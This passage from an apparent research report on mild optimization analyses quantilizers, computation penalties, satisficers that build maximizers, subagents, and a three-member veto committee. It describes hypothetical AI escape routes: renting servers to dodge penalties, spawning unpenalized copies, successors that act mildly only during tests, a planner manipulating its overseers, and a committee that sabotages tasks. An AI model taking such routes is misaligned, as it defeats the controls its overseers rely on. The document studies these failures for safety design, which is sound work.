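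Such a small q also requires a lot of computation. If a quantilizer works by drawing samples, it must draw about a million plans for every one it keeps and predict the results of each well enough to rank them. This may be feasible for short answers, but a plan for medical research could involve thousands of steps. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, therefore treats the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

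## Limiting effort, and staying mild when delegating or self-modifying

Under the effort criterion, a system is mild if it limits how much search or computation goes into choosing its actions. This can conflict with quantilization, since a quantilizer may have to examine a million plans to find one it can use. An AI painter that considers only ten plans will probably never find the one that fills the galaxy with pink cars. Designers could set a fixed limit, as they do for computer opponents in games. Megan Kinniment, an AI safety researcher, suggested penalizing the agent for computation instead, so that it decides for itself when to stop.

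Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, starts from the fact that a real AI is part of the world it acts on. Its thinking takes place on physical chips, so its utility function can refer to those chips just as it can refer to cars. If the agent spends an amount of computation C on finding plan s, its total utility is:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U(s) - \text{cost}(C)$$

The agent still maximizes expected utility, but searching for a better plan now uses up some of the utility that the better plan would bring.

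### The ticket machine

In Kinniment's example, a machine sells tickets for a price c each. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as they like but can cash in only the best one, for the number printed on it. The tickets represent plans, and c represents the effort of thinking of one more plan and evaluating it.

Suppose the player's best ticket so far is r. A new ticket x helps only if it is higher than r, in which case the player gains x − r. The average gain from one more ticket is therefore:

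$$\int_r^1 (x - r)\,dx = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

The player should stop once this is no more than the price, which happens when:

$$r \ge 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

Looking one ticket ahead is enough. The best ticket so far never gets worse, so if another one isn't worth buying now, it won't be worth buying later.

If each ticket costs 0.005, the player stops at the first ticket worth 0.9 or more. One ticket in ten is that good, so the player buys ten on average, spends 0.05, and cashes in a ticket worth 0.95 on average. At any price above 0.5, even the first ticket costs more than it is worth on average.

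A maximizer whose utility falls the longer it thinks can therefore behave just like a satisficer. In this example it also behaves like a quantilizer, because the first ticket above 0.9 is a random draw from the top tenth of all tickets. But the base distribution here is whatever the agent's search produces, and nobody has reason to trust that distribution as they might trust a human painter.

The agent also becomes less mild as the stakes rise or its thinking becomes more efficient. If the prizes become 1,000 times larger and the ticket price stays the same, the player holds out for a ticket in the top 0.3 percent and buys about 316 on average. If faster chips make each ticket 100 times cheaper, the player buys 100 instead of ten. To keep the agent equally mild, a designer would have to keep raising the penalty on thinking as the agent became more efficient or took on more important work.

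Developers already have a simple way to penalize computation. Kinniment mentions adaptive computation time, a method by Alex Graves in which a neural network determines how long to keep computing and is penalized during training for the extra time. Penalizing deliberation alone is harder. A general penalty also applies to the computation needed to carry out a plan, so it changes which plans the agent prefers as well as how hard it looks for them. The penalty might have a welcome side effect. When further checking isn't worth the penalty, the agent does best to use as little computation as possible, which could include turning itself off.

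### A penalty that partly protects itself

Kinniment assumes that any real penalty on thinking will have loopholes. For example, the agent might rent a server and do its thinking there without being penalized. By the agent's own standards this would be an excellent plan, but Kinniment claims that the penalty makes the agent less likely to find it. When the agent makes its first choice, it is still penalized for every plan it considers, so it takes the first one that is good enough. If plenty of ordinary plans are good enough, it will probably take one of those.

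Suppose one ticket in 100,000 is an escape plan and carries the highest number. A player who stops at 0.9 gets an escape plan only once in 10,000 games, while a player who buys a million tickets will almost certainly find one. A flawed penalty can therefore somewhat reduce the chance that an agent exploits its flaws, which few other safety measures do.

The protection wears off over time, as Kinniment acknowledges. If the chance of escape is p at every step, the chance that the agent has escaped by step n is:

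$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If p is one in 10,000, the chance of escape is about 10 percent after 1,000 steps and 63 percent after 10,000. Once the agent has escaped completely, it goes back to maximizing. A partial escape is dangerous too, because it gives the agent less reason to limit its thinking, so it searches harder and is more likely to escape completely. Kinniment warns that this could produce sudden, hard-to-predict changes in behaviour, and doesn't expect a simple version of the idea to keep real agents mild.

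The estimate also depends on escape plans being rare among the plans the agent thinks of. One reader asked why the agent wouldn't build a copy of itself without the penalty. Kinniment replied that the self-protection is meant to make such plans less likely. That is a fair answer for an agent that would have to invent the plan, but it is less reassuring for one that already knows how to rent a server, since it might think of copying itself early on.

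### When the easiest plan is to build an optimizer

A penalty on the agent's own thinking also gives it a reason to have something else do the thinking. Stuart Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) makes this point about limits in general. If an AI must achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles, it can use those cycles to create a subagent (a second agent that works for it) with the same goal but no limit. Limits on energy fail in the same way. Switching off the original AI afterwards would do little good.

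An AI could do this without wanting to escape anything. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay written as a story, describes a language model that has no goals of its own, keeps no memory between answers, and can do about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it to write code for each one, and run all the code. In the story's worst case, the resulting programs start improving one another and grow into a powerful optimizer. The model made very little effort, and it offered the program because it was a good answer to the question.

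The user in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. Real systems often omit this human review. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents now write code, call tools and propose changes to their own components, and how many systems use an automated check to decide whether to apply a change.

This is why some researchers add the stability criterion, under which a system is mild only if it does not create, or turn into, something that optimizes hard. The other criteria describe only how a system behaves now.

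### Approving of mildness and insisting on it

An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its present way of choosing. It is reflectively stable with respect to a property, such as mildness, if it approves only of successors that share that property. A mild agent that is consistent but not stable is willing to stay mild, but it might also approve of a successor that isn't mild.

A satisficer with threshold θ approves of any successor design d that meets this condition:

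$$E[U \mid d] \ge \theta$$

Building another satisficer can meet a satisficer's threshold, so the satisficer is reflectively consistent. Building a maximizer can meet it too, so the satisficer isn't reflectively stable. By contrast, in Yudkowsky's example from *Reflective stability*, an agent that cares only about paperclips will normally build only agents that also care only about paperclips. Stability therefore preserves bad properties as well as good ones.

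A related design, the meliorizer, keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. It can approve of another meliorizer, but also of a maximizer if it expects the maximizer to do better. Yudkowsky called the search for an alternative the "other-izer" problem. Arbital's *Other-izing* asks for a way of choosing that an agent with limited computing power could use and that is preferably reflectively stable. Maximizing fails the first requirement because no real agent can calculate the expected utility of every possible action.

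Kinniment suggests that an agent whose preferences penalize thinking might be stable by default, since it is a maximizer and has no special rule to abandon. This is true of its preferences. If they penalize only its own thinking, however, the agent can keep them forever while a subagent thinks without limit. The agent's preference for saving its own effort would remain stable, but that does not guarantee mildness.

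### Do satisficers become maximizers?

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a self-improving satisficer has a very easy way to reach its threshold, and Yudkowsky makes much the same argument. It has four premises:

1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches its threshold.
2. It is able to turn itself into a maximizer or to build one.
3. A maximizer would achieve at least as much expected utility as the satisficer.
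4. Creating the maximizer is easier than working out how to do the task.

If all four are true, creating a maximizer is an acceptable plan and probably one of the first that the satisficer will find. Armstrong concludes that, without very good rules against this, we should expect satisficers to be as dangerous as maximizers.

Several readers objected to the definition of a satisficer. One pointed out that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Another preferred to cap the utility function, but as Armstrong answered, such an agent is already a maximizer. The argument applies only partly to an agent with both an upper and a lower limit. If the agent must produce one pink car on average, it will reject a successor that makes as many as possible, but it could still accept one that would do anything to keep the average at exactly one.

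The objection about agents already above their threshold seems right, but only about motive. In most cases the satisficer is willing to become a maximizer but doesn't want to. A reader called BruceyB found a case where it has to. Sally, who wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total is only 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the nine to get ten, so its expected total is nine. Sally therefore meets her threshold only if she becomes a maximizer before the toss.

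Sally's problem arises because her threshold equals the best average anyone could achieve in the game. With a threshold of 8.5, she could stay as she is. Even with her original threshold, she could solve the problem by deciding in advance to refuse the first offer and making every other decision as before. The example shows that a satisficer may need to maximize when its threshold is very demanding, but it is weaker evidence about satisficers with easy tasks.

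Whether an AI can modify itself depends on what counts as modification. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, predicts that AIs will eventually be able to change themselves freely, perhaps by learning to understand and edit their own weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Until then, designers could try to deny an AI access to its own code, but this would not rule out every form of self-improvement. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) also counts making tools, making successors and learning, none of which requires an AI to edit its own code. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2015 post, a reader suggested running the AI on specialized hardware that hides its code. One reply was that the AI might work out its own design by watching how it runs, and that a world with such an AI would be full of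 tools for building others.

*Other-izing* notes that a satisficer could create non-satisficing machinery inside itself or in its surroundings even if it never rewrote itself as a whole. A ban on self-modification would therefore have to cover many small, convenient tools, such as a sorting routine that returns the top-scoring plan.

The claim that a maximizer does at least as well is true almost by definition, as long as the two agents have the same goal, knowledge and options. Armstrong allows an exception for a world in which others punish an agent for being a maximizer. A more important exception in practice is that the attempt to build a maximizer might fail. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that capable AIs have reasons to avoid improving themselves. A successor might have different goals, and Salib observes that it wouldn't want to change back, because it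 would want to preserve the goals it had. To be safe, the original AI might first have to work out how to read goals from a neural network.

This obstacle should deter a maximizer more than a satisficer. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that the successor's goals go wrong and no pink car appears. An AI that maximizes the chance of a pink car will prefer to do the job itself if it can succeed 99.9 percent of the time. A satisficer with a threshold of 95 percent can accept the successor, which has a 97 percent chance of success. It could even accept a successor that wanted something different, as long as it painted the car first.

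Much therefore depends on whether creating a maximizer is the easy option. It isn't for painting a car, but building an AI to find a cure for a disease might be easier than finding the cure directly. Creating a maximizer also becomes easier as AI tools improve, because an optimizer that once took years to build may later take a single instruction. Armstrong's argument establishes that a threshold doesn't keep an agent mild, but how often a satisficer would create a maximizer depends on its task, its tools and the order in which it considers plans.

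### Why quantilizers do better

A satisficer treats building a maximizer like any other plan that meets the threshold. A quantilizer also considers how likely a trusted source is to do it. If that source is a human painter and q = 0.01, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the painter to respond to the job by building a maximizer, however highly it rates the plan. The same limit applies to rewriting its own code, as long as designers include such rewrites in the base distribution.

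A quantilizer isn't strictly reflectively stable either, because it can choose a maximizer as its successor, though it is unlikely to. Small chances add up over many separate choices, as they do for Kinniment's agent. The protection also depends on how rarely the trusted source builds powerful optimizers. Human painters hardly ever build them, but AI engineers do so as part of their job, so a quantilizer that copied an AI engineer's way of solving problems could build them rather often.

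### What the theorems say about self-modification

Formal work on these questions mostly concerns whether agents keep pursuing their original goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) models agents that can change either how they will act or what goals they will have. If a perfectly rational agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals, its later selves will serve those goals as well as the original would have.

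Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that small imperfections can change this completely. They consider an ε-optimizer, an agent whose choices are initially at most ε worse than the best available. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor of γ < 1 per step, so its expected total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ).

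A loss of δ that begins at step t looks like a loss of only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ from the first step. The agent tolerates anything up to ε, so it may change itself in a way that later costs, on average, up to:

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

For example, let ε be 0.01 and γ be 0.9, so that the most the agent can earn is 10. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

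| Step | Largest average loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can come close to these losses, so the formula isn't overcautious. The possible losses are much smaller for agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong information. If the agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 in the same example, and this limit doesn't grow over time. This is because the agent won't make a change that looks bad according to its own utility function, which is nearly correct.

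This is awkward for mild optimization, because a system that deliberately accepts less than the best has the same slack as the ε-optimizer, and could use it to make a change that looks harmless now but has large effects later. The theorem is about lost value, so it doesn't show that the agent becomes a maximizer. The agent might just as well become useless. The theorem also describes the worst case, in which the agent can change itself in any way at any time, nobody corrects it, and its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification. A designer could remove that last condition by penalizing self-modification, if there were a good definition of it.

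Another option is to inspect every proposed successor and approve only the mild ones. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check can do this perfectly. Suppose a check always finishes and approves exactly those updates that make a program better. Someone can then write a program that runs the check on itself, behaves badly if the check approves it and behaves well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the check doesn't help. The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. Scoring mild programs 1 and all others 0 would meet these conditions, if mildness depends only on behaviour.

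A designer can still be safe by rejecting any successor that might not be mild. A check that rejects everything never approves a maximizer, but it also rejects every mild successor. Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by testing a limited number of candidates for a limited time, but the guarantees then apply only to the test. They construct a chain of updates in which each update raises the test score while the true score falls. Similarly, a successor could behave mildly during the test and stop once it ends.

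Research on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, has reached a similar limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an upper bound on the probability that an agent violates its safety rules over many steps, even if it creates other agents and both its learned values and its planning are slightly inaccurate. But if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever violate those rules, although a procedure can decide whether it will do so within a fixed period.

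Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a self-modifying system can still learn reliably from limited data. In one of their examples, a system fits curves to data and allows more complicated curves whenever this seems to help. Without a cap, the curves eventually become too flexible for the data to determine. They prove that the general guarantees of learning hold if and only if the capacity of all the models the system might reach is limited. Capacity is roughly the variety of patterns a family of models can fit. Their rule therefore accepts a change only if it clearly improves results on fresh data and keeps capacity under a cap.

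This suggests judging a change by everything it makes possible later, which a satisficer that considers only its next successor doesn't do. It doesn't show how to keep a system mild, because capacity isn't the same as optimization.

Safety properties can also erode without anyone choosing to remove them. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that language models became less safe over successive rounds of training on their own outputs, even though the initial models and the outputs were safe. The experiments covered two model families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. They didn't measure mildness, but the results are a reason to retest it after each round of self-training.

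It is unclear how urgent this problem is. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) asks whether alignment needs to be reflectively stable before people can safely delegate useful intellectual work to AI systems based on language models. Reflective stability would rule out properties that "uninstall themselves", but it may be hard to achieve. An AI that designs its own replacements needs it, though an AI that paints for one afternoon under supervision probably doesn't.

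### A thermostat, a successor, a contractor and an accident

The stability criterion also needs to define what counts as creating a hard optimizer. Suppose the car painter installs a thermostat to keep the garage at 20°C overnight so the paint dries properly. The thermostat steers the temperature toward a target and corrects for draughts, so the heated garage is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. But installing it shouldn't count as creating a hard optimizer. The thermostat measures only temperature and can only switch a heater on or off, so it can't keep the garage warm if someone unplugs the heater.

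Next, suppose the painter's arm wears out, so the painter builds another painter with the same limits to replace itself. This seems fine too, as long as the two share a single budget. If every painter gets one second of thinking time and may build another painter with its own second, the series can think forever. Similarly, ten painters with a budget of 5 bits each could together steer by up to 50 bits.

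*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) contains the closest formal counterpart to such a rule. It proposes penalizing an agent for creating others that aren't recursively corrigible, meaning that they and any agents they create in turn must accept correction. Replacing "corrigible" with "mild" would give a version of the stability criterion. The proposal assumes a known list of actions that create the wrong kind of agent, but leaves open how to make that list complete. As a stopgap, the paper suggests including any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

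That list would miss a painter that hires a maximizer. Suppose an AI service already exists that will do anything to turn a given car pink, and the painter pays for it. The painter has created nothing but has aimed a hard optimizer at the car. Hiring a body shop that tries to make as much money as it can is similar, but usually harmless because the shop has limited power and has to obey the law. Hiring should therefore count to the extent that it directs more optimization at the target than there would otherwise have been. The behaviour criterion gives some protection here, since an ordinary painter wouldn't hire such a service, but that protection would weaken if powerful AI services became common to hire.

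Finally, a hard optimizer can arise by accident. The painter might search millions of small programs for one that mixes the perfect pink, and the winning program might make its own plans to secure pigment. Or the painter might imagine how a brilliant chemist would solve the problem, in so much detail that the imagined chemist does real planning. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) treats simulating an optimizer as a way of creating one. Such accidents should count fully against the system, because an optimizer created by accident is just as dangerous as one built on purpose.

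The table compares three simple rules on these cases.

| Case | Create no optimizers | Train no maximizers | Count all the thinking the system causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Mild successor | Forbids | Allows | Allows within a shared limit |
| Hired maximizer | Allows | Allows | Forbids above the limit |
| Accidental optimizer | Forbids | Allows unless it came from training | Forbids above the limit |

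Counting all the thinking that a system causes gives the best answers but is the hardest to put into practice. Kinniment points out how difficult it is to hold an agent responsible for its successors' thinking without also holding it responsible for everything people think in the future. For example, a painter that paints a car pink causes a lot of thinking if the neighbours argue about it. Designers could count only thinking aimed at the painter's goal, but then they would have to recognize what thinking is aimed at. Armstrong doubts that anyone can say where a subagent begins. A corporation or an employee might be one, and a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a slow computer.

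In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong tried to measure subagents by how they process information. A paperclip lies behind one of 100 doors, and opening any door seals the others. An AI programs a robot to fetch the paperclip, but the AI must go to sleep before a loudspeaker announces the right door. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, while one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. The second robot's higher success rate shows that it uses information the AI never had, which is a reasonable sign that it makes some of the choices itself. The thermostat would score low on this measure, and a maximizer to which an AI delegates its task would score very high.

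Armstrong then added a guard who blocks the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to see where the guard is, and an unarmed one has to bargain or deceive. The most destructive robot needs the least information, so a limit on information processing would favour using the bomb. Armstrong expected this approach to fail without some further idea. At a minimum, a designer would also have to limit what the robot does to the guard, which again requires a good measure of side effects.

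## A committee of one planner and two members with vetoes

Alexander Bistagne, an independent alignment researcher, proposed the committee in "Control by Committee", a November 2025 LessWrong post that the site files under *Mild optimization*. The post suggests a general research direction in which several agents act in the world as one, using some protocol to combine their preferences. Its main example is a committee of three.

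The designers choose a target, T, such as a particular car being pink. One member, Planner, proposes a plan, and the other two, Wanter and Unwanter, each approve or veto it. If both approve, the committee carries out the plan. Otherwise it takes the null action, which is safe but useless. All three members maximize expected utility, but they have different utility functions:

| What happens | Planner | Wanter | Unwanter |
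|---|---|---|---|
| The committee takes the null action | 0 | w | 1 − n |
| It carries out a plan and T happens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It carries out a plan and T doesn't happen | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Planner cares only about having a plan carried out. Wanter and Unwanter take opposite sides of a bet about T, and either can refuse the bet and get the null action. The designers set w and n, both between 0 and 1.

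### The approval band

Let p be the probability that T happens if the committee carries out the plan. The plan is then worth p to Wanter, who approves if this is more than the null action is worth. It is worth 1 − p to Unwanter, who does the same:

$$p > w \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - p > 1 - n, \;\text{ that is, }\; p < n$$

A plan therefore passes only if p lies in the approval band between w and n. With w = 0.6 and n = 0.9, the null action is worth 0.6 to Wanter and 0.1 to Unwanter. A plan with p = 0.75 is worth 0.75 and 0.25, so both approve it.

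Any plan is worth a total of 1 to the two of them, and the null action is worth a total of 0.7. They jointly lose the difference, 0.3, by doing nothing, and this is also the width of the band. If w were higher than n, they would have nothing to gain from any plan whose chances they agreed on.

The committee would vote as follows on four invented plans for the car.

| Plan | p | Wanter | Unwanter | Result |
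|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the galaxy with pink cars | 0.99999999 | Approves | Vetoes | Null action |
| One tin of paint | 0.97 | Approves | Vetoes | Null action |
| One hurried coat | 0.80 | Approves | Approves | Carried out |
| Leave the owner a brochure about pink paint | 0.05 | Vetoes | Approves | Null action |

The committee refuses to fill the galaxy, but also to do the job properly. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a 2024 post from the SatisfIA project, describes a shopper who wants apples and can either walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time only two times in three. If T is coming home with apples, the committee likewise vetoes the walk and approves the public transport.

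Designers could raise n to 0.98 so that the tin of paint passes. But on an easy task, most competent plans have a p close to 1, so some ordinary ones will always be above the limit.

### Why it might be mild

Bistagne believes that p will stay inside the band as the committee becomes smarter and more powerful, and that the committee is therefore a mild optimizer. Bistagne asks readers whether this is right. The arguments for and against it below are this report's own unless credited to someone else.

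The committee removes the most familiar reason for extreme behaviour, because Unwanter vetoes the near-certain plans that a maximizer prefers and a satisficer accepts. Wanter would prefer to make the car's colour more certain, but only Planner can propose plans, and it has no preference about the colour.

The members' opposed goals should also help expose misleading descriptions of plans, because an error in Planner's description usually favours one side of the bet and gives the member on the other side a reason to look for it. In a single vote, neither member can do better by misrepresenting its preferences, because its vote matters only if the other member approves, and it is then choosing between the plan and the null action.

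From the outside, the committee has the same goal as a SatisfIA agent told to make T happen with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Bistagne's design reaches that goal by giving three maximizers different objectives, which is attractive if maximizers turn out to be easier to build than agents with a target range.

The claim holds only if more capable members estimate p more accurately, they vote according to those estimates, and a plan with p inside the band is mild.

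### When members misjudge a plan

Wanter and Unwanter each vote using their own estimate of p, and their estimates may differ. Suppose Wanter puts p at 0.95 and Unwanter puts it at 0.7, so both approve. If Wanter is right, the committee carries out a plan that the band was supposed to exclude.

When the members disagree about p, the rule passes the plan exactly when both are optimistic, however large the disagreement. A plan passes even if Wanter is sure that T will happen and Unwanter is sure that it won't, because each expects to win the bet. If Wanter instead puts p at 0.5 and Unwanter puts it at 0.95, both veto the plan, even though its true p might be an acceptable 0.75.

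A careful member would allow for this. Wanter's vote matters only if Unwanter approves, and Unwanter's approval is evidence that p is lower than Wanter thought. The members could also pool what they know and vote using one shared estimate. This would stop them from betting against each other, but neither would catch a mistake in the shared estimate.

More accurate estimates help, but how much depends on who chooses the plans. Suppose every available plan has a true p of 0.97, and Unwanter's estimates have normally distributed random errors. If Planner can predict the estimates, it can search for a plan whose p Unwanter underestimates enough to approve it. The table gives Planner's chance of finding one.

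| Typical error in Unwanter's estimate | Planner considers 1 plan | 100 plans | 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.02% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.01 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

This is Goodhart's law again, with Unwanter's estimate as the proxy. The last two rows support Bistagne's claim, since halving the error from 0.02 to 0.01 defeats a search through 10,000 plans. But these errors follow a bell curve, which makes large ones very rare, and heavy-tailed errors would shrink much more slowly. A smarter committee also has a smarter Planner, whose plans may be harder to judge. The claim holds only if Wanter and Unwanter improve at judging plans faster than Planner improves at finding plans they misjudge, and nothing in the design ensures that.

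Planner gets a utility of 1 for any plan that the committee carries out, so it gains from exploiting the members' mistakes only if an honest plan might fail to pass. Approval is rarely certain, however. If both members' errors are typically 0.05, the hurried coat passes about 97.7 percent of the time, and a plan in the middle of the band, with p = 0.75, passes about 99.7 percent. If Planner could raise that to 99.9 percent by writing a more persuasive description, or by interfering with how the others form their estimates, it would.

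Planner is a maximizer with a 0-or-1 goal, which is to get its plans approved. The perfectionism about the car that Unwanter was meant to stop is therefore replaced by perfectionism about approval. Ordinarily this might only lead to clearer plans, but if Planner is much more capable than the other two, it could lead to manipulation.

### Whether the votes follow the estimates

Even a member that estimates p perfectly must also have the goal its designers intended. The utility functions are easy to write down, but an AI trained to act as Unwanter might learn a different goal that produces the same votes during training.

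Testing may not settle the matter. In *Proving Computational Hardness of Verifying Alignment Desirata*, Bistagne sought funding to prove that nobody can verify, in the worst case, that a black-box agent (one whose inner workings are hidden) will never betray people. Bistagne argued that this is at least as hard as verifying that a program will run forever, which no general method can do. Bistagne later produced a formal version but wrote that the results weren't especially clear.

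A worst-case result wouldn't rule out testing particular agents, or agents whose workings people can inspect. Still, it is a concern for the committee, because the committee's safety depends on two members continuing to vote as intended. If Unwanter turns out to want something else, no other member can enforce the upper limit.

The number of votes matters. The post describes one proposal and one vote. If a veto led to another proposal, Wanter might reject a plan with p = 0.65 in the hope of getting one with 0.85, and the members would start to bargain. Rerunning the committee can also push the chance of success well above n. If each run has a 0.75 chance of turning the car pink and the owner reruns the committee after every failure, the chance of success within three runs is 0.984. To prevent this, T would have to refer to the car's colour at the end of the series, and the members would have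 to foresee the later runs.

### Plans that all three members value equally

Suppose that the estimates are perfect, that every member has the right goal and that they vote only once. The claim still fails, for a reason that follows directly from the utility functions. A plan that the committee carries out has these expected utilities:

$$EU_{\text{Planner}} = 1, \qquad EU_{\text{Wanter}} = p, \qquad EU_{\text{Unwanter}} = 1 - p$$

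Only p appears. If two plans have the same p, every member values them equally, whatever else they do to the world.

Here are two plans with p = 0.75:

- **Toss a weighted coin and perhaps paint.** With a probability of 0.77, use one tin of paint. Otherwise, leave the car alone.
- **Toss a weighted coin and build a maximizer either way.** With a probability of 0.75, build an AI that does everything it can to make the car pink. Otherwise, build one that does everything it can to stop the car from ever being pink.

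Most people would call the first plan mild, though a little odd. The second plan results in an extremely hard optimizer however the coin lands. The committee approves both plans, and Planner has no preference between them.

This is the coin toss between maximizing and minimizing that the SatisfIA team rejected as catastrophic for safety. *Aspiration-based designs 2* describes giving an acceptable ending a chosen probability as a special case of hitting an average. An approval band is a slightly looser version of the same goal. An action can also be to give a subtask to another agent, so the framework allows building a maximizer.

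Greater capability makes this worse. A committee of ordinary painters can't build a maximizer, so its plans are mild by default. A very capable committee might be able to make T almost certain or almost impossible, and it could then use the coin toss between those extremes for any band the designers choose.

Planner might even slightly prefer it. The chance that a hurried coat succeeds depends on the weather, the paint and the owner, and the other members may estimate it differently. If a coin with a known weight decides everything and each maximizer is nearly certain to succeed, anyone would calculate that p is very close to 0.75, and both members would be almost sure to approve. The coin toss about whether to use a tin of paint is nearly as easy to judge, so the advantage may be tiny, but a maximizer would still act on it.

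### Side effects and failure

The committee also ignores side effects. MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer paper describes a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it crashes the market. If T is "the fund makes a profit this year", the committee could approve a plan that makes a profit 75 percent likely and crashes the market.

Putting safety into the target, so that T means making a profit without a crash, can backfire because the committee approves only plans with more than a 10 percent chance of failure. Suppose a plan is 99 percent likely to make a profit safely, so Unwanter vetoes it. If Planner adds a 14 percent chance of crashing the market, p falls to about 0.85 and both members approve. Planner could have added a harmless way to fail, but no member has any reason to prefer one.

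Limiting side effects therefore requires a separate member with a veto. This third voter could reject any plan with more than a 0.1 percent chance of a crash. Bistagne's general idea of combining agents allows this, but the extra member would protect only against harms the designers had thought to describe.

The null action causes a further problem, because Wanter's and Unwanter's payoffs for it don't depend on whether T happens anyway. Suppose the car's owner has already booked a repaint, so the car has a 97 percent chance of being pink if the committee does nothing. A harmless plan, such as sending the owner a birthday card, leaves p at 0.97, so Unwanter vetoes it. A plan with a 25 percent chance of losing the booking lowers p to about 0.73. Wanter gets 0.73 from this plan and a flat 0.6 from the null action, so it approves the plan, even though the plan makes the pink car it wants less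 likely.

Planner gets nothing unless the committee acts. If a task is already going well, the committee sabotages it. The designers could make the null action's payoffs depend on T, but Wanter and Unwanter would then have to predict what happens if the committee does nothing, and the default distribution would matter again.

### Drawing the plans from a trusted source

Most of these problems come from Planner's freedom to choose any plan that passes. Designers could replace Planner with a sampler that draws plans at random from a trusted base distribution, such as the plans of ordinary human painters. The sampler's choice would not depend on whether a plan would pass, so it would not favor plans that mislead the members with vetoes.

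Let γ(a) be the base probability of plan a, and let A be the total base probability of all the plans that pass. If the committee draws again after every veto until a plan passes, it carries out each passing plan with this probability:

$$Q(a) = \frac{\gamma(a)}{A}$$

No plan becomes more than 1/A times as likely as under the trusted source. This gives the committee the quantilizer's guarantee, with A in place of q, so its expected harm is at most 1/A times the source's. If the committee instead draws only once and takes the null action after a veto, no plan becomes more likely than under the source.

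The repair handles the maximizer plan reasonably well. If human painters would build maximizers one time in a billion and half of all their plans pass, the committee will build one in at most two of every billion runs. This guarantee holds even if Wanter and Unwanter make mistakes, because A is the share of plans they approve, rightly or wrongly. But the guarantee is weak if they approve very few plans.

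It is less clear what the two vetoes still contribute. In the quantilizer example, the hurried coat is the only plan the human painter might choose that falls inside the band. The painter uses it 40 percent of the time, so A is 0.4 and the repaired committee always gives the car one hurried coat. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 has the same limit on how much more likely any plan can become.

| | Chance of a pink car | Chance of filling the galaxy | Most by which any plan becomes likelier |
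|---|---|---|---|
| Human painter | 90% | 1 in a million | 1 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 97% | 2.5 in a million | 2.5 times |
| Repaired committee | 80% | 0 | 2.5 times |

The committee does worse than the human it copies because Unwanter removes the plans that work best. A quantilizer gets the highest expected utility that its guarantee allows, so a committee that discards the top-ranked plans loses expected utility without improving that guarantee.

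Discarding the top could still be worthwhile if the designers knew more about it. *Mild optimization* lists a 2023 question from Alex Altair, "Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?", and Unwanter does that. If plans with a suspiciously high p are mostly frauds or disasters, cutting them off prevents harm that the general guarantee has to allow for. In the painting example, it prevents 2.5 galactic disasters in every million runs but leaves 17 cars in every hundred unpainted. That is worthwhile if the galaxy plan is bad enough, which it clearly is. For most everyday tasks, it would be better to set n just below the level at which suspicious plans begin, if that level is known.

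The repaired committee also inherits the quantilizer's difficulties with learned imitators, repeated choices and tasks that people hardly ever manage.

### How the committee scores on the five criteria

The committee does best on the steering criterion. In the published version of Garrabrant's measure, which puts the default distribution first, a plan with p below n that makes T more likely can never exceed this score, whatever the default chance of T:

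$$OP < \log_2 \frac{1}{1-n}$$

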